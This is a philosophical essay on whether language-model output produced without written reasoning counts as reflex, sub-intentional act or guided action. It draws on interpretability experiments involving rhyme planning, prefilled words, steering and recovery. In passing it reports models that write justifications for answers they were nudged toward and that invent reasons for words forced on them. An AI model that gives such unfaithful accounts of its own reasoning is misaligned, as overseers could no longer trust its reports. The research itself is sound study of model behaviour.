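Nobody can look inside the man with the book to see whether he has a plan for his tongue, but researchers can do something close to that with a language model. They can record its internal activity as it writes, change part of that activity and see what it writes instead. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 did this with models that had not first written out any reasoning. The results help show whether such output is more like a knee jerk or a spider's walk.

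### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

1. The model takes in all the text so far, such as a user's question.
2. The text goes through a fixed stack of layers. Some process the information at each token's position, and others, called attention layers, carry information from earlier positions to later ones.
3. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.
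4. The program running the model picks one token, often partly at random, and adds it to the text.
5. The model runs again on the longer text.

One trip through the layers, called a pass, is somewhat like a reflex. The same text always leads to the same probabilities, and a pass, like a finger snap, is over before anything could correct it. The model also can't take a token back once the program has picked it.

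The next pass takes in the new token along with everything before it, so it can respond to a bad choice. It might fit the rest of the sentence around an odd word, or produce "wait" and start again. What a language model has already written therefore affects every later pass, although its weights, the learned numbers, stay the same during a conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity, but this is true only of the weights. Such a loop still isn't enough for control, since each turn of a rolling snowball also depends on the turns before it, and the snowball doesn't correct anything.

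A pass can also be more complicated than a knee jerk. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model, activity standing for Dallas led to activity standing for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore reached its original answer in two steps without writing the steps down.

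We can roughly separate three kinds of output. In the first, a model recites something it has memorized, such as the alphabet. In the second, it answers without first writing out any reasoning, and we can call this output undeliberated. In the third, which many models can produce, it writes pages of reasoning before it answers, which looks more like deliberation.

The borders between these cases are not sharp. In the Dallas example, the model used a memorized shortcut from the question to "Austin" alongside the two steps. When a model reasons in writing, it still produces each token of that reasoning without first reasoning about it in writing. The written reasoning also doesn't always produce the answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models then wrote out reasoning that justified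 it. In such cases the model had probably settled on the answer before it began writing the reasoning.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produces one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

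To find out how the model produced the line, the researchers built a more readable model that imitates it, with parts, called features, that often stand for recognizable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity for "rabbit" in the original model, it tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. When they added activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

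Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal activity over 85 first lines that ended in one rhyme, such as "-ight", and subtracted the average for another rhyme. Adding the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line usually made it switch rhymes. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. It still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to it. Similarly, when the researchers changed the answer a model was going to give to an ordinary question from "eye" to "heart", it became more likely to write "a" than "an" beforehand.

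This is good evidence that a model can have a target several words ahead, but weaker evidence of guidance, which requires a readiness to correct. We could test for correction by keeping the target fixed and disturbing the words leading up to it, perhaps by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line, to see whether the model still reached "rabbit". These experiments mostly changed the target instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. A simpler explanation is that the activity at the line break makes "rabbit" more likely, along with phrases that often lead up to it, and that nothing checks the line's progress. The line would then depend on the target as a dart's path depends on the player's aim, without any correction along the way.

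In Gemma2 9B, two small components of the attention layers keep drawing on the end of the first line while the model writes the second. They make a difference only at certain points, usually near the end. In four couplets, changing just these two components reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the effect of changing the rhyme. This makes the model look less like a thrown dart, because the target goes on influencing the writing after it has begun, as Frankfurt thought the causes of an action should. We still don't know whether anything in the model compares the line with the target.

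### Words that someone else put there

Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which is called prefilling. The words then appear in the model's turn although it didn't choose them, much as the patient's arm goes up because the physiotherapist lifts it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can tell the difference in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025. The test went as follows:

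1. A Claude model reads a sentence and has to give the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter forces the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that. It usually answers that it was an accident.
4. In another run, the experimenter also plants the concept of bread in the model's internal activity at the point where it reads the sentence. Now the model more often answers that it meant to say "bread", and it makes up a reason why the word came to mind.

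Lindsey used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a forced word. As controls, he planted either no concept or the concept of a different word. Planting the matching concept made the model less likely to disown the word than either control did, and the effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Planting it after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its internal state before the word appeared, and not just on whether "bread" suits the sentence.

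The invented reasons show why it is risky to rely on what models write about themselves. Carruthers makes the same point about people, who readily give a reason for something they did out of habit.

A related test, in which a model has to report whether someone has planted a thought in its activity and name the thought, also calls for caution. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and guessed common things such as an apple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) proposes comparing tampering with a model's internal activity to odd changes in the prompt, to tell whether models detect the tampering or just anything odd. A general ability to detect oddness can't fully explain the bread result, which depends on planting the *right* concept. But *Emergent Introspective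 Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a fairly modest mechanism that checks how likely the word was given the model's earlier activity. That would be enough to disown "bread" without the model also representing that it had intended something else.

Disowning a word also differs from correcting it, because the model is answering a question about a word already there and might have carried on if nobody had asked. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the check can happen very late. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to think of a food, and prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". When they asked whether its answer had been prefilled, the model gave a high probability that it had. They then replaced its stored record of the question with the record of a question specifically about haggis. Across five topics, such swaps lowered the probability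 from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap had this effect even when they made it after the answer was finished, just before the verdict. So this model apparently compares its words with its earlier plan only when it has to report on them.

A different process operates while the model is writing. G. and Lindsey measured the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy:

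H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. H is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When "Haggis is" began an answer to the open question about food, H stayed higher over the next few hundred tokens than when the same words began an answer to a question about haggis. This held for all eight topics tested. The effect was reversed in the base model, the version before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

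Part of the explanation is how surprising each new token is. If the model gave a token probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. G. and Lindsey found that the proportional change in uncertainty from one token to the next roughly follows a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The numbers a and β come from fitting the line to the data. Since H is also the average surprise the model should expect, S − H measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. More surprising tokens leave the model less certain about what comes next. When the researchers artificially raised the activity that tracks surprise, the model's uncertainty also rose, so the connection is causal. Surprise could serve as the signal a self-correcting system needs that something has gone wrong, but becoming less certain doesn't return an answer to its earlier direction.

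In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models return to their own choice after text arguing for another option is inserted into their output. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings of the question. When the inserted text was unfinished reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the position it argued for in 48.6 percent of cases. In about half of these, the model still said, when asked, that the text was its own. People in the drawing experiment similarly corrected their hand movements without knowing it. When the inserted text was the start of the answer itself, the opposite was more common. In 28 percent of trials, the model continued from the inserted words but correctly said that they were not its own.

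Returning to a preference looks more like correction than disowning a word does, but it can happen without detecting an error, as when a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. The question about games is still in the text, and it may simply push the model toward indie games more strongly than the inserted words push it toward blockbusters. The model would then return to its usual answer without comparing anything. Every model Wang and colleagues tested was much more likely to abandon inserted text that opposed its usual answer than text that supported it, which fits either explanation.

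### Getting back to the topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, with continuous interference, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain how to do various things, from mathematics to housekeeping. While each model answered, they boosted its internal activity for an unrelated idea on every token, at a strength chosen so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

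In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted the concept of body positions inside the model. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, despite a stray reference to optics.

This is close to what Frankfurt meant by a purposive movement. The boost explains why the answer went off course but not why it came back, since the boost was still there when it did. Llama-3.3-70B started again in only 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8 percent of all answers. The four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time. Without the boost, no model started again in 7,892 trials.

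The model may restart because an internal monitor detects the disturbance or, more simply, because it reacts to the off-topic text it has written. To test the simpler explanation, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of answers that had gone off topic to the same model with the boost switched off. It started again in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under the boost, and about 95 percent of the new attempts were better. This suggests that the text alone can trigger a restart.

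This is evidence against a special internal monitor, but not against guidance. A driver notices that the car is drifting by looking at the road, and she is still in control. A model that changes course when its output from one pass becomes input to the next is using feedback in much the same way.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterward, since the boost continues. Any recent text on the right topic should help. In 447 cases, the researchers compared three conditions, all with the boost on, and scored how relevant the continuation was:

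| What the model had to build on | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Ordinary on-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
| Its own text after starting again | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own restart raised it by 45.8, so recent context explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest may come from an internal process that counteracts the boost, or a sentence like "I made a mistake" may be especially good at keeping later text on topic.

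When the researchers set 26 features linked to self-correction to zero, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of answers. Zeroing randomly chosen features didn't reduce restarts, which suggests that some of the machinery for self-correction is fairly specific. But when the researchers trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, it restarted its answers more often and was no more likely to improve them. A model can learn to write "wait, that's not right" without getting better at correcting its mistakes, so the phrase is poor evidence of control.

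Frankfurt required correction that is at least fairly effective, and 3.8 percent falls well short of that. But the push was strong, and the researchers counted only recoveries that the model announced. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the figure to 14.8 percent. The model seems to have sometimes corrected its undeliberated output, but not reliably.

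### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

All these tests involve disturbing what a system is doing and seeing whether it corrects for the disturbance. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes.

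Suppose someone rewires a house so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts the air conditioner instead of the heater. On a cold day the thermostat will turn on the air conditioner and leave it on as the room gets colder. It normally corrects the temperature well, but it doesn't adapt when its signal has a new effect. A person in the house would soon learn to do the opposite. The criterion therefore excludes thermostats, while Frankfurt's readiness to correct has trouble excluding them. Researchers can apply the criterion by varying how actions lead to outcomes and checking whether the system's policy changes as a result.

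The answer for a language model depends on what we count as the system. If developers train the model by rewarding good results, and different actions start to produce those results, training will change its policy. After training, the weights are fixed. If a user then explains that two buttons have swapped functions, the model may well press the other one. We could call that a new policy for pressing buttons, or the same policy as before, which already covered how to respond to such an explanation. The rhyme and recovery experiments don't settle this, because they changed what happened inside the model, not the effects its words would have.

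In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure how goal-directed language models are, meaning how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. They tested models on separate parts of a task, used the results to predict how well each model should do on the whole task, and compared that prediction with its actual performance. Most models fell short, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference. This method distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that doesn't fully use it, but it takes the goal for granted, since the researchers supply it.

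Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a measure called empowerment, which is the most information a system's actions could carry about what it expects to observe next:

E = max I(A; O)

Here I(A; O) is how much one can learn about the observation O from knowing the action A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a system has three possible actions and each leads to a different observation, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but if all three lead to the same observation, its empowerment is zero. Wilson and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent could go left or right, where it might find cheese or get a shock, or go first to a cue. By changing the agent's model of the maze, they produced versions with no, intermediate and high agency, as measured by empowerment.

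Like efficacy in Dung's profile, empowerment concerns how much difference a system's actions could make, not whether it is trying to achieve anything.

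## Which category fits AI behavior

We can measure how much difference a system's actions could make and still not know what kind of doing, if any, the output it produces without deliberating is. Two ordinary cases make this question easier.

In the first case, a chatbot opens nearly every reply with "Great question!", whatever the user asks. Nobody asked for the phrase, and it adds nothing to the answer.

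In the second, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's input. The model writes a command to open a settings file, but someone has renamed the file, so the command returns an error. Without writing out any reasoning, the model then writes a command to search the neighboring folders. The search finds the file, and the agent fixes the bug.

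O'Shaughnessy, Frankfurt and Burge developed their categories for people and animals, so we can only infer what they would say about these cases. Steward, Barandiaran and Butlin have written directly about machines.

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) distinguishes the question of whether a system is an agent at all from the question of whether a particular stretch of its behavior is an action. The two are easy to confuse, but the second makes sense only if the answer to the first is yes. Philosophers writing about healthy adults could skip the first question, but nobody can skip it for a chatbot. A phrase in its output that is neither a reflex nor an intentional action might be something in between, or it might not be an action at all.

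### The chatbot's pet phrase

An AI's habitual "Great question!" looks like a verbal counterpart of idle tongue movements. Similarly, a lecturer may begin every answer with "So" and be surprised when a student mentions it. If sub-intentional acts exist, her "So" is a good candidate, since she has no reason for saying it and doesn't notice it.

But we think of her "So" as something she does partly because of what else she can do. O'Shaughnessy in 1980 and Steward later both start with a subject who can already act, and then ask about what it does idly. The chatbot's phrase can therefore be sub-intentional only if the chatbot is a subject that can act.

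Philosophers disagree about whether AI behavior is intentional. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that Anandi Hattiangadi argued at a symposium in Montreal that today's language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. By contrast, according to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which are programs that add things such as memory and stored goals to a language model, have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory of mind. Their main example is the Smallville characters, whose goals and memories are English sentences.

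Patrick Butlin replies that representing a goal isn't the same as wanting something. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man with an internal state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he sees nothing good in having radios on. Like a desire, the state combines with his beliefs to produce behavior, but it gives him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin thinks human desires are much more connected to one another. They grow out of common sources of reward, people revise them when they conflict, and frustration helps to drive the revision. The Smallville characters, by contrast, were simply given their goals by their designers.

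If the chatbot does have intentions, and intentionally answers the user, "Great question!" would be idle in much the same way as the lecturer's "So". O'Shaughnessy's test is whether an agent who decides to stop a movement can halt it at once. The lecturer hears the complaint and decides to stop. The chatbot may well drop the phrase when the user tells it to, but we would need some reason to think that a decision comes between the user's instruction and the chatbot's next reply.

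The coding agent's search is a poor candidate for a sub-intentional act, whether or not the agent has intentions. The search has an obvious purpose, to find the file. If the agent has intentions, the search resembles the steering of a driver deep in conversation, which O'Shaughnessy considered intentional throughout. If it has none, he could not say that it was trying to do anything and would presumably deny that it acts.

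### What corrects the course, and whose is it?

Frankfurt's notion of guidance suits the coding agent much better. The renamed file interrupts the task, and the agent's search allows the task to continue. The actions of whoever renamed the file explain the interruption but not the search, so the behavior meets Frankfurt's condition for a purposive movement.

Researchers can study this by varying the obstacles. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones as they varied the grid size, obstacle density and goal structure. Its performance depended on how hard the task was, but stayed about the same when they altered the grid without changing the difficulty. An agent that had only memorized routes would probably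 have done worse on the altered grids.

Frankfurt also requires that the mechanism making the corrections be the agent's own, and with AI it isn't obvious what the agent is. *The Pando Problem* contrasts two candidates, the single conversation and the underlying model that all the conversations share. The shared model is a bad fit for guidance because its weights may be in use in thousands of tasks at once and no task changes them, while an obstacle such as a missing file arises in just one task.

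The single conversation is a better candidate for Frankfurt's agent. Beckmann and Butlin discuss which of the things associated with a language model would be its mind, if anything is. They argue for what they call the virtual instance view on the ground that streams of attention sustain "quasi-psychological connections" from one token to the next. If so, the error message and the search that follows belong to one continuing process. But the model receives the error message only because the surrounding program ran its command and passed on the result. The correction therefore depends on the whole running program, including the model, the tools and the record of the task so far. This whole program seems to be the best candidate.

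Two objections concern how little unity such a program has. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that the characters people seem to talk to are the user's projections, because several copies of a model may help produce one conversation. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language agents remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory and tools.

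These objections count more against a mind in the conversation than against something guiding the task. A ship can hold its course although its helmsmen change every four hours, provided each one reads the log and the compass. It could do so even if a helmsman forgot everything between glances at the log. We would have to say that the ship and its crew keep the course together, rather than any one helmsman, and we can say the same of the program.

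Some corrections still shouldn't count as the program's own. If the user types "try the other folder", the user is doing the correcting. Many programs also repeat a failed command a fixed number of times. That is more like a pupil adjusting to light, because it involves one part of the system and doesn't depend on the task. The search for the renamed file, by contrast, uses the user's request, the error message and the folder layout together. A researcher could test whether automatic retries are responsible for a correction by turning them off and seeing whether the agent still gets around the obstacle.

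The chatbot's phrase has no comparable course to keep to. One could force the reply to begin with "Well," and see whether the model still wrote "great question!" If it did, the phrase would be surprisingly persistent, but that might just be because it is very probable in that position.

Because thermostats also correct what they do, some philosophers will think that guidance is too easy to meet. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, are less worried about this. They describe agents by how far they have seven capacities:

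- representing the environment, oneself and the available options
- having goals and directing resources toward them
- assigning expected values to those options
- selecting and starting behavior on that basis
- planning and monitoring oneself over time
- learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva has a few, since it can swim toward light, dodge immediate threats and find a good place on a reef to settle. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up when it finds enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent", as long as we keep their limits in mind. By this standard, the coding agent clearly qualifies. The standard is less useful for the chatbot's phrase, because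 it applies to whole systems and doesn't distinguish their actions from their other outputs.

### Does random sampling settle anything?

Frankfurt might accept that the coding agent acts, but Steward probably would not. She doubts that a paramecium beats its cilia, and tentatively suggests that the paramecium may belong with "a robot or a self-driving car" because it may be easy to predict. A robot's program and surroundings together settle how it moves, and she sees no need to add that the robot settles anything itself. A coding agent isn't easy to predict, but Steward also thinks that an agent must be able to do otherwise in exactly the same conditions, and being complicated doesn't give a system that ability.

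Sampling might seem to provide it. Suppose that after the error message, the model assigns a 70 percent probability to starting a search and 30 percent to apologizing and giving up. If the program always picks the most likely option, the search is inevitable. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the agent might do either, even with the same text and weights.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this kind of randomness adds indeterminacy but not authorship. When a program draws a token from a distribution, nothing in the system endorses the result or commits to it. Keshet is writing about moral responsibility, which requires commitments that an agent can recognize as its own and answer for. A spider wouldn't meet that requirement either, so it can't be a requirement for minimal agency. But Steward can accept Keshet's point about randomness, because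 she also denies that a chance event is a case of settling.

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, so the same starting number gives the same draws. If determinism were true, sampling with these numbers would leave nothing open in Steward's strong sense. Connecting the program to a truly random physical process could change that, but then an event such as a particle's decay would settle whether the agent searched or gave up.

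A defender of the coding agent could say that the model does contribute something, since it makes the search more likely than the apology. A person's reasons may also make one choice more likely without guaranteeing it. Steward would presumably answer that the person also makes the choice, beyond whatever made it likely. But it is hard to say what this further contribution is, and until Steward explains it, it is easier to see that a random draw doesn't count as settling than to see what an animal has that the program lacks.

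Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". The user delegated how to find the file, so in one everyday sense it was up to the coding agent. But that doesn't show that the coding agent could have done otherwise, just as a homeowner leaving it to the thermostat when to turn on the heat doesn't show that the thermostat could have.

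Keshet also writes that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model samples its own outputs and training strengthens those that earn reward. The draws provide the variety from which the model learns, though this doesn't make them choices. Similarly, a young bird has to try a few butterflies before it can learn to avoid some of them.

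### Needs without an organism

Burge's primitive agency requires functioning, coordinated behavior by a whole organism, and neither of the two systems is an organism. We could drop that requirement and look only for coordination, which the coding agent shows when it uses its model, memory and tools together in one task. But the agent has no need like the paramecium's need for food. If it never finds the file, it isn't clear that it has failed by any standard except the user's.

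Barandiaran and Almendros give the strictest answer. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed in 2009 and conclude that a language model fully meets none of them. It lacks individuality because, unlike a cell, it isn't the product of its own activity. It lacks normativity because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it isn't the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposefully structured tasks without having a purpose itself.

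The description fits the chatbot, which writes nothing until someone writes to it. The coding agent does better on asymmetry, because once it has a task it keeps issuing commands and responding to the results, but it does no better on the other two conditions. Barandiaran told the Montreal symposium that today's AI may be intelligence without agency.

Clémence Bergerot used nearly the same three conditions at the symposium and reached a milder conclusion. She finds rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning systems, since they differ from their environment, influence it and adjust their behavior to get more reward. These features remain limited because designers set both the goals and the boundary between the system and its environment. The two speakers therefore disagree more about whether goals set by designers can count at all toward agency than about the facts.

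Several people at the symposium thought the source of the goal was decisive. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that agency involves pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems have ends that people assign them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artifacts, which get their purposes from someone else. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. He has a good point, since animals such as spiders do not choose their need for food either.

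But Barandiaran can accept that nobody chooses their basic needs. His view requires that some outcomes be good or bad *for* the agent. A spider that catches nothing starves, whereas the coding agent is in the same condition whether or not it fixes the bug. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing, and stopped running when the money ran out, would have something like a need and a reason to look after itself. Barandiaran would probably want more, since the program still wouldn't build and repair its own parts, but it would be considerably harder to say that nothing was at stake for it.

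Training might supply norms in a different way. Butlin borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that learning from feedback can give a trait a function, just as natural selection can. Training preserves combinations of weights because of what they do, so they could have functions in this sense. This would give an AI system standards of success that don't depend on the current user's wishes, which is close to what Burge meant by a natural norm. But a heart has a function without being an agent, so Butlin needs to explain how learning can give a whole system a goal and not just give its parts functions.

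### Butlin's argument from reinforcement learning

He starts with a problem for Dretske. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Some of its internal states came to indicate pandas, and training connected these states to the answer "panda" because they indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for action, although it seems only to sort pictures.

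What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to where its outputs lead. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Reinforcement learning is different, as a simple game shows. A character has to pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points and ends the game. In one common method, the system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts the estimate according to this error:

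R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system just received, and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it just took. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9 and the system corrects half of each error. The first time the character opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The system is now more likely to pick up the key, though that action itself has never earned a point.

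Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and holds that something is an agent if and only if learning of this kind explains some of its outputs. He also bases his account of goals on this learning. Sequences of actions earn the reward, and the whole system interacts with the environment over such a sequence, so the goal belongs to the whole system. The table lists his 2022 verdicts on several kinds of system.

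| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained on labeled pictures | No | Its outputs don't affect its later inputs |
| Planner using a model that a programmer supplied | No | It doesn't learn |
| System learning which of several slot machines pays best | Usually not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| Game player trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | It learns to act for the sake of later rewards |
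| System trained to copy that player's moves | No | Its own learning ignored what the moves lead to |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | During training, its outputs didn't affect its inputs |

On this view, a system that can no longer learn may still be an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. This matters for language models, whose weights don't change during use.

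The last verdict in the table doesn't cover most of today's chatbots, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, often using people's ratings of their replies. Whether this makes them agents depends on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole reply, the chatbot resembles the system playing slot machines, because the rating ends the episode and the next question doesn't depend on the reply. If an output is a single token, each one changes the model's next input, and training can favor a token for what it makes possible later in the reply. The slides on Butlin's more recent work report that he accepts such chatbots as agents at the level of tokens, while noting that developers train them on single prompts rather than whole conversations. He now treats a chatbot without this training as a borderline case. He accepts the Smallville characters and has no doubts about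 Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts at a task and uses the results in later ones.

The coding agent's behavior may fit the category of action even better than the chatbot's. Developers can reward the agent when its finished program passes its tests, perhaps dozens of commands after it searched for a file. If the model searches for missing files because searching led to working programs in the past, its search is an action by Butlin's standard. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems.

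But suppose a second coding agent learned only by imitating transcripts of the first, and now issues exactly the same commands. Butlin would say that the first agent acts and the second doesn't. The copied bird raises the same difficulty, and Butlin accepts the consequence in both cases. Someone who wants to predict whether a system will get around the next obstacle will care much less about the agents' different pasts than about the similarity in what they do, and Frankfurt would agree.

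Training may have strengthened the chatbot's opening compliment because people gave higher ratings to replies that began with one. The phrase would then be there because of its effects, and Butlin could call it an action. But a rating applies to the whole reply, so training may also strengthen words that merely happened to be in good replies. Developers could investigate this by training two copies of a model, one with raters who see the whole reply and one with raters who don't see its first sentence. If only the first copy developed the habit, the phrase's effect on raters would be the likely explanation.

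In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The coding agent might do this without writing anything down, since language models can select a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it. But selecting a word in advance is different from comparing several courses of action by their results, and we can't tell from the agent's successful search which of these, if either, took place.

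### Anything like a motor representation?

The activity that stands for a planned rhyme does resemble a motor representation in one respect. It specifies an outcome and helps produce the words that lead to it. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether language models contain representations that resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs. He focuses on features such as planning and "directive function", roughly the function of bringing something about instead of describing it.

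The experiments with ordinary and reverse pliers suggest a way to look for such states in the coding agent. Researchers could give it two tools that open files with quite different commands. If some of the model's internal activity was the same before it opened a file with either tool, that activity might specify the outcome and not just the next few tokens. The researchers would then have to change that activity and see whether the agent did something else.

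Even if the result were positive, the coding agent might have no separate motor level for an intention to direct. Butterfill and Sinigaglia distinguish motor representations from intentions by format, and the format of motor representations reflects what a body can and can't easily do. The coding agent has no body, and both its instructions and its commands are text. The comparison would be closer for the robots that Barandiaran and Almendros mention, in which systems built on language models take in images and produce movements.

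The closest human parallel to the chatbot's "Great question!" is the man who wanted nail scissors and brushed his teeth instead. A user's question triggers the phrase much as the man's familiar surroundings triggered the brushing. But he guides his toothbrush while brushing, whereas the phrase lasts only a few tokens and contains nothing that needs guiding.

### The best fit for each case

"Learned behavior" best describes the chatbot's phrase. Whether the phrase is also an action depends on why training produced it. If training produced it because raters approved of it, it is an action on Butlin's account, though a very slight one. If it only happened to accompany good replies, it is more like a person's accent, which is learned and affects everything she says but is not a further thing she does. "Sub-intentional act" would be the better term only if the chatbot also does other things intentionally,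 and the phrase alone gives us no reason to assume that.

Guidance fits the coding agent best, assuming that the agent is the whole running program and that neither life nor consciousness is necessary. Butlin's account is a useful supplement, because a history of learning from results would distinguish the agent from a thermostat, which Frankfurt's criterion doesn't do. At the symposium, Sebo described a minimal kind of agency consisting of goal-directed behavior, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy, and placed it below the kind that involves beliefs, desires and intentions. There is a good case that the coding agent has this minimal agency when it works around the missing file. Anyone who agrees with Barandiaran that an agent must have something at stake will reject that conclusion.
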